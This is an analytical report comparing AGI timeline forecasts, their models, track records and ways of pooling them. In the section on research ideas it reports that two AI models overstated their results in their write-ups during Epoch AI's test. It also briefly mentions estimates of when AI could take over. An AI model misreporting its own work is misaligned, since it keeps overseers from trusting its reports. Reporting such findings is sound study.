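According to 80,000 Hours, the crowd's median forecast in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. Most of the fall since October 2022 had happened by early 2025. The forecast dates then moved later for much of 2025, by three years at the median and seven at the 75 percent mark, before moving earlier again in 2026. In March 2026, the median was still September 2032. The newest forecast is close to the one from early 2025, despite the two shifts in between.

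The early part of the curve was steadier than the median, since the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 was at least 25 percent in all four snapshots.

Metaculus forecasters consider it very unlikely that AGI will never arrive. In early 2025, they gave only a 1.7 percent chance of a date after 2199, while the median LEAP expert gave a 20 percent chance that most panellists would not agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Metaculus forecasters do not have to assume that development will continue undisturbed. Among the possible influences on the date listed on the site in March 2026, a Chinese war against Taiwan had the most votes, followed by strong US regulation of AI companies.

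### Volunteers and recruits

Forecasts from October 2022 allow an unusually clean comparison between a self-selected crowd and a recruited group. The XPT superforecasters, who stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, answered a question with essentially the same tests as the one on Metaculus. Their median was 2060, while the Metaculus median that month was 2040. Their 25th percentile was 2048, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. The tournament also made participants work in teams and argue with one another, which may have affected their answers, but the largest difference was in who took part. People who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time are probably more interested in AI than most, and 80,000 Hours thinks this affects Metaculus's dates.

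Even among skilled forecasters, those more interested in AI expect AGI sooner. Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an excellent record who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave about a 28 percent chance of AGI by 2030 when they answered the same question in 2023. Studying AI closely may persuade people that AGI is near, in which case their early dates deserve extra weight. But people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to study AI, and then the dates mostly reflect who chose to study it. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

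A self-selected group can still be right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group of volunteers, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for AI's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results.

The main benefit of recruiting a panel is that outsiders can see who was asked and organisers can follow the same people over time. When the superforecasters on LEAP raised their estimate of AI's impact, the institute could compare each person's new answer with the old one. Metaculus, by contrast, grew from 1,499 forecasters in early 2025 to about 1,900 in the second half of 2026, so newcomers may account for some of the movement in its medians. Recruiting people doesn't make a group neutral, though, as the Summit's invited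 attendees show.

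## Forecasts built from trends and models

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes how it reaches its forecasts, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. People who answer a survey or join a panel don't have to show how they reached a date. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, moving them earlier each time. It now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

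### How the model reaches a date

METR gives AI models software tasks that skilled people have already completed, and works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50 or 80 percent. This length is the model's time horizon. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend until it reaches a threshold, a guess at the time horizon an AI would need to do all of an AI company's coding.

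Suppose the best model has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour, and the threshold is one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The time horizon must double 11 times to reach it. This takes five years if each doubling takes 5.5 months, and less than four years if each takes 4 months. Raising the threshold to three working years adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace.

This arithmetic holds only if whatever drives progress keeps growing as it has in the past. The forecast therefore tracks the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power. The threshold then becomes an amount of effective compute, and the forecast date moves later if chips, money or researchers become scarce.

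The last step is a feedback loop. As AI takes over coding, researchers can test ideas sooner, so software improves faster and AI takes over still more of the work. Once AI does all the coding, further gains come mainly from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

The authors run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a distribution of arrival dates. Only some of the values come from data, and the authors guess the rest. They then adjust the distribution by judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the model's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

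### How the milestones relate to AGI

Because definitions of AGI vary so much, the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts more precise milestones.

| Milestone | Definition | Relation to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Covers one occupation |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, with research taste equal to the best human's | Covers one field, but could speed up the rest |
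| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work | What the group means when it does say AGI |

An automated coder might not replace doctors, lawyers or even AI researchers. The superhuman AI researcher matters more for AGI because a company could run many copies of it to improve AI itself. The model then estimates when these improvements would produce AI that matches top experts in every other field, but the group calls this estimate very rough. None of the milestones requires AI to do physical work.

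### The April and August updates

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change mostly to time horizons. METR had revised its tests, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he judged an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to roughly mid 2029.

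By August, the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group therefore added two more trends, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company, which the group extends to the level it would expect once AI can do all the coding.

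A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now U, the automated coder needs an uplift of A, and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, the lowest figure METR found in a study of software developers, moves the date to spring 2030. Keeping the uplift at 2 but using a doubling time of 10 months would move it to early 2030.

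The revenue trend is also hard to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, as its revenue has grown about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold.

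Kokotajlo found it reassuring that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate forecasters had made them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare events with their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first estimated that measurable progress was running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to 75 percent. At the higher rate, the automated coder would arrive in mid 2027.

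The August forecasts for the automated coder, after each author's adjustments, were:

| | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors gave these points instead of quartile years. Halstead also gave a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, so the quartile years for that forecast are about 2027, 2029 and 2033. The three authors share a model and nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90 percent dates span 40 years.

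### METR's study of Anthropic

The November update came mostly from one new report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers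 gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also warned that the tests cover well-specified tasks, that Anthropic's models are close to the top scores on many of them, and that the link to broader ability is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.

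Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show steady progress apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, but that the internal models make this reading hard to defend. Redwood Research's Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

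Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling software progress without extra compute requires nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra's final estimate, which allows for uncertainty in these numbers and for ideas getting harder to find, is about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

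### How the November update reached 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) separates AI's contribution to the speedup in progress from other contributions. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

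All the authors now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, so all of them reach a 25 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and some reach 50 percent by then. A donor who accepts these dates has about a year left to influence how companies build AGI.

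Extending different recent trends gives different dates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it will reach the required level in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gives mid 2028. None of these projections allows for AI speeding up research further.

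Among the full model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later in the simulations that also had a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

The authors updated their model in a standard way, by keeping only the runs that fit new evidence, but so few fitted that the model itself may be wrong. If it is, the remaining runs are a poor guide to 2027. The authors looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. The agreement among their methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of the methods depend on data from one company.

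### Forecasters who read the evidence differently

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That milestone is much closer to top-expert-dominating AI, to which Lifland and colleagues assign a 35 to 65 percent chance with a deadline one year earlier. The disagreement is still large, but comparing 2027 with 2040 overstates it.

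Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. This doesn't necessarily show agreement with the AI Futures Project, because Legg has used "Minimal AGI" to mean AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower bar than matching top experts. Legg's position has changed very little since 2001, and throughout that time Legg has given human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2028.

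Others changed their forecasts much more after METR's study. Patel would earlier have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

### What the trends measure

Software tasks are unusually easy for AI to practise because a computer can often check the answer, and AI companies concentrate on them. Progress in coding may therefore overstate progress elsewhere. *METR Time Horizons* acknowledges that models could reach the top of the current tests without becoming AGI. It also notes that the broader Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the acceleration wasn't limited to METR's coding tasks.

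Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the evidence about AI research but thinks the real disagreement among forecasters is about the step from AI research to general expertise. An AI that could do all AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that nobody can collect quickly. METR's study covered only AI research, so it isn't evidence about this step. The objection applies much more to the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI than to the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher.

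A different problem with the measurements of coding uplift is that they are probably biased. METR (2026) reports that early-2025 AI models slowed experienced developers down in a randomized trial, while newer models made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The newer estimate is probably too low, because some developers who expected AI to help refused to work without it. Staff surveys probably overstate the speed-up. Anthropic's employees put their average speed-up at 4 times in April 2026, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample and its framing. Lifland and colleagues need the trend in uplift more than its exact level, so a constant bias would have a limited effect on their forecast. But if employees have become more enthusiastic as the tools improved, the surveys overstate the trend as well.

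### Whether progress keeps speeding up

Time horizons could grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or faster, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The AI Futures Project prefers the faster curve. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. Nobody knows when this would start. In the December 2025 model, switching to an exponential trend delayed Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast forward to 2030.

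The recent pace may not last. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that much of it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, companies can't keep expanding it so fast. METR's finding that growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration weakens this explanation for the past year, but doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

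Thomas Kwa of METR built a model that doesn't use time horizons at all, because changing a single assumption about their growth could move the AI Futures Project's automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 adjustable quantities instead of 33. Software efficiency, S, improves at the rate

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

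Here L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. People do only the tasks AI can't, so they get through their work twice as fast when f is 50 percent and 100 times as fast when it is 99 percent. The share f rises as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100 percent.

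Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and got a median date of 2032 for AI doing 99 percent of them. If Cotra is right that researchers now work about ten times as fast, AI can already do around 90 percent. Starting from that share and doubling Kwa's initial growth rate for effective compute brings the 99 percent date forward to between mid 2027 and late 2028. These dates are close to the November update even though Kwa's model makes cautious assumptions, but they depend heavily on whether the tenfold figure is right.

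### What limits research besides coding

An AI company could automate all its coding and still wait weeks for experiments to finish. If computing power for experiments is the main limit, extra programmers, human or AI, add little. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in this computing power probably helped cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different use of the same chips. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thought, and progress would depend more on how many chips Anthropic can buy.

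Research also depends on good ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully succeed.

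These results fit with METR's. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. AI can speed up people who choose what to try long before it can choose well itself. Halstead cites preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's Opus 5 already matches human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Inventing a new method is harder to practise, and only one task in Epoch AI's test covered it.

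The superhuman AI researcher needs this ability, and an estimate of how much AI helps human researchers can't show how close it is. Repeating Epoch AI's test with the companies' internal models, on methods invented after those models were trained, would provide better evidence. If the models still achieved only a small part of the human gain in mid-2027, the November forecast would look much too early.

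## Comparing the distributions and their track records

The median dates for AGI reported so far range from 2030 to 2116. The table below compares the main forecasts. "Missing" marks a year that isn't in the published results and can't be confidently estimated from them.

| Forecast | When made | Event | 25% | 50% | 75% | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | about 2033 | 2047 | 2060 to 2100 | Science continues undisrupted |
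| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | about 2060 | 2116 | missing | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI on the market beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | as above | missing | 2047 | missing | It happens before 2100 |
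| Summit on Existential Security attendees | February 2026 | Machines can do over 90 percent of jobs | 2030 | 2033 | missing | none |
| Metaculus | second half of 2026 | One system passes four tests | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | none |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | early 2026 | AI matches top experts at almost all mental work | 2028 | 2030 | about 2036 | none stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | as above | by end of 2027 | missing | missing | No deliberate slowdown |
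| Toby Ord | early 2026 | AI could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | missing | 2038 | missing | none |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | missing | 2040 | missing | none stated |

The researchers' 25 and 75 percent years are estimates interpolated between published points. Kokotajlo's 75 percent year is estimated from a breakdown by US presidential term in Ord's essay for Forethought, which gives 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next and 13 percent for the one after. These add up to 76 percent by January 2037.

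AI Impacts has published its overdue 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "sooner than we thought", but the announcement gives no dates for AGI, so the table still relies on the 2023 answers.

### Why the dates differ

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power, and a central estimate of 2047 from the large survey of researchers. Besides using a different method, the survey is older, asks about a more demanding event and covers a much broader group of people, so the gap between the dates in the table can't be attributed to any one cause.

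A few comparisons vary one factor and hold almost everything else fixed, which gives a rough idea of how much that factor matters. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the tasks question or the occupations question, and the medians were 69 years apart. In October 2022, Metaculus's volunteers and a recruited group of superforecasters answered questions with essentially the same tests, and their medians were 20 years apart. Between then and early 2025, Metaculus's median moved earlier by ten years. Each of these effects is large enough to account for many of the gaps in the table.

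Even specialists can lose track of which event a date refers to. The same review of forecasting methods describes the researchers' 2116 forecast as requiring "economic deployment", although AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore adoption. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until an AI system has certain abilities, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A funder who wants to reduce the risk from AI probably cares most about the last of these, but none of the forecasts in the table is for it. Ord comes closest by asking when AI could take over if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend).

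Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their three distributions, which Ord reproduces, have very different medians but overlap a good deal. All three have the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts.

The date of a forecast matters more each year, because forecasters are changing their minds quickly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 the group's forecasts were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's distribution in the table gives only a 10 percent chance of AI matching top experts by 2027. By November, the lowest figure among the group's authors was 35 percent.

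The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave their 2050 forecast about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had seen the report when it made its November forecast, so the two forecasts are based on different evidence. A reader can adjust the LEAP forecast for the time that has passed, but would have to ask the experts how they would react to the report.

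The choice of respondents matters too, since the people who gave the earliest dates in the table are mostly those who spend the most time thinking about AGI. Their accuracy on questions that now have answers is some evidence of whether they know more than the other respondents.

### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

The middle half of the Summit attendees' medians runs from 2031 to 2036, but that range only shows how much the attendees differ from one another. The LEAP experts' range of 2039 to 2065 seems to show how unsure a typical expert is, so the widths of the two ranges, five years and 26 years, aren't directly comparable.

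A pooled forecast, which combines many people's distributions into one, contains both kinds of spread. With equal weights, they add up exactly when measured as variances:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's mean dates.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements with each other each account for roughly half of the variation across all its questions. If the AGI question is typical, the pooled forecast has twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast, which makes it about 1.4 (the square root of 2) times as wide. The 26-year gap between the quartile years would widen to about 37 years. These figures are approximate because quartile years don't scale exactly with variance when a distribution is lopsided.

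Published charts can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The charts of the AI researcher survey include a 95 percent band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95 percent of the individual researchers' curves would cover almost the whole chart. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation ranged from 1 to 60 percent for 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103.

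### Taking out the conditions

The LEAP experts' quartile years assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
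| 2099 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

A straight line between the 40 percent and 60 percent points puts the overall median at about 2057, seven years later than the published figure. The same method gives a 25 percent year of about 2042 and a 75 percent year of about 2091. The 75 percent estimate is very rough because its line covers more than three decades and the curve probably flattens over that period.

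The overall quartile years of 2042, 2057 and 2091 are the ones to compare with Metaculus's 2028, 2030 and 2036. Removing the condition hardly changes the early part of the forecast but adds 26 years to the late part. This difference therefore matters most to a funder deciding how much money to hold back in case AGI arrives late.

These figures multiply the medians of separate answers, and the result can differ from the median of the panellists' own overall forecasts. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100, 80 and 40 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50, 90 and 20 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 50, 72 and 8 percent, and their median is 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each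 panellist's answers before taking the median.

The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts before 2028 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Removing that assumption requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past 2027 would multiply the group's figures by 0.7, which gives about 25 to 46 percent.

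### How analysts turn answers into a curve

The researchers' dates in the table depend partly on the choice of curve and the method of averaging, which respondents did not see. Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis to find out how much these choices affected the results.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's three pairs of a year and a probability. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it can match any two points exactly but usually misses the third. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were very poor. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which makes the odds several hundred times higher than the respondent's.

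These errors arose because the fitting method minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. This gave a miss of five percentage points the same weight near 50 percent as near 99 percent, although near 99 percent such a miss turns a small chance of failure into almost none. Adamczewski tried an error measure that penalises such misses more heavily, and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the averaged results much, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

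The averaging method matters much more. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Taking the mean of everyone's years would not work, since a few extremely large answers would dominate the average. Another method averages the odds by multiplying them together and taking a root. It gives more weight to extreme answers:

| Two people's probabilities | Ordinary mean | Mean based on odds |
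|---|---|---|
| 1 percent and 10 percent | 5.5 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 0.1 percent and 10 percent | 5.05 percent | 1.0 percent |

This is attractive if people who say 0.1 percent really mean it. But many researchers gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer can determine the combined odds regardless of everyone else's answers. Adamczewski therefore used the median probability for each year.

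Combining the forecasts by median makes the result look more certain than combining them by mean. Most researchers gave a very low probability that all occupations will be automated by 2060, but a minority gave high ones, which raise the mean and barely change the median. Most are nearly certain that it will have happened by 2500, and there the mean is pulled down by a doubtful minority. The median curve therefore starts rising later than the mean curve and approaches 100% sooner.

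| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20 percent | 80 percent | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2110 | 79 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2103 | 55 |

The last row combines the answers to two questions that produced very different dates, but it has the narrowest range of the three. This is because taking the median discards the views of the minorities who expect AGI much earlier or much later than most, so a reader who saw only that row would think AI researchers were fairly sure which century AGI will arrive in. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

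For a funder, the mean of probabilities is usually a better choice than the median. If a fifth of equally credible researchers are sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the rest are sure it won't, the funder should plan for the mean, a 20 percent chance, rather than the median, which is zero.

### Pooling the two invented distributions

The same choice arises when a funder combines two forecasts. The aggressive distribution from earlier has quartile years of 2, 5 and 10, counted from the start of 2027, and the conservative one has 10, 25 and 40. Averaging their probabilities gives a 12.5 percent chance of arrival in each of years 2, 5, 20, 25, 40 and 80, and a 25 percent chance in year 10, which appears in both. The combined quartile years are therefore 5, 10 and 25.

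The alternative is to average the quartile years themselves, which gives 6, 15 and 25.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | year 5 (2031) | year 6 (2032) |
| 50 percent | year 10 (2036) | year 15 (2041) |
| 75 percent | year 25 (2051) | year 25 (2051) |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | 25 percent | none |
| Latest possible date | year 80 (2106) | year 50 (2076) |

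The two ways of averaging the forecasts give similar quartile years but differ greatly at both ends. Averaging years removes the latest dates and rules out AGI before the end of 2032, although one of the two original forecasts gave it a 50 percent chance by the end of 2031. Averaging years makes sense if both forecasters are estimating the same distribution and each has made a random error. If they have different theories of how AI will develop and one of them is probably right, averaging probabilities is correct because it keeps both possibilities open.

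Two funders could publish the same quartile years and still have quite different reasons to hurry, because quartile years can hide differences in the chance that AGI arrives early. For example, if the two forecasts are pooled with a quarter of the weight on the aggressive distribution, the quartile years are 10, 25 and 40, the same as for the conservative distribution alone. But the pooled forecast gives AGI a 12.5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2031, while the conservative one gives it no chance.

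### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of years, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow one. When two equally capable forecasters disagree, each will be closer to the truth about half the time, so it would be odd for either to give the other's view almost no chance. The people who disagree also come from different fields and have evidence that no single person is well placed to judge.

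Ord adds that many of these forecasters have wide distributions of their own. In each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, the 10th and 90th percentiles were at least 50 years apart. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

The argument is harder to apply to people who claim special knowledge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Amodei can see unreleased models, and METR's study of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that the public can't read. Insiders with much better evidence don't have to give outsiders' forecasts the same weight as their own, but outsiders can't check that evidence and have to allow for the possibility that people who run AI companies are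 too optimistic about those companies.

Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey had not thought much about when human-level AI would arrive and answered in about 15 minutes, while the AI Futures Project has spent years on its models. Yet under its August 2026 model, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues described in November was very unlikely. Careful modelling may justify giving a forecast more weight, but that record doesn't suggest that the forecast's range should be narrow.

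Counting forecasters can also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because several people who rely on METR's measurements, or on data from a single company, are closer to one source of evidence than to several. Some of Ord's examples are 2023 forecasts that the forecasters have since changed. Pooling old forecasts with new ones can exaggerate how much people disagree today.

Some forecasters are therefore more credible than others, but this affects Ord's conclusion less than one might expect. If a funder gives the aggressive distribution three quarters of the weight and the conservative one a quarter, the combined forecast still has a 19 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2046. To get that chance below 5 percent, the funder would have to give the conservative distribution less than a fifteenth of the weight. Defending a narrow forecast would mean almost completely dismissing the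 people who disagree, and nobody's record so far justifies that.

Ord's argument doesn't establish where the middle of the distribution should be, and it gives no particular support for an upper limit of 100 years. Both depend on how much weight each forecaster gets, and different reasonable weights could put the median several years earlier or later than 2038.

Three of the forecasts imply a similar risk of having very little time, although their medians range from 2033 to 2047 and they cover different events. Ord gives about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within five years. The 2023 researchers' answers about tasks imply a 20 percent chance by 2031, and the typical Summit attendee gave 25 percent by 2030. Metaculus is well above them, at about 50 percent by the end of 2030, and the LEAP experts are well below, at 20 percent by 2039.

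### How the forecasters have done

Nobody has a track record on AGI, but many of the people who forecast it have also forecast nearer events. The largest early test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and subject experts therefore did about equally well, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

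Individual participants did not forecast more accurately than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were harder to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But participants also erred consistently on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

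In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters and the public but had still underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

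| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4 percent | 5.7 percent |
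| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

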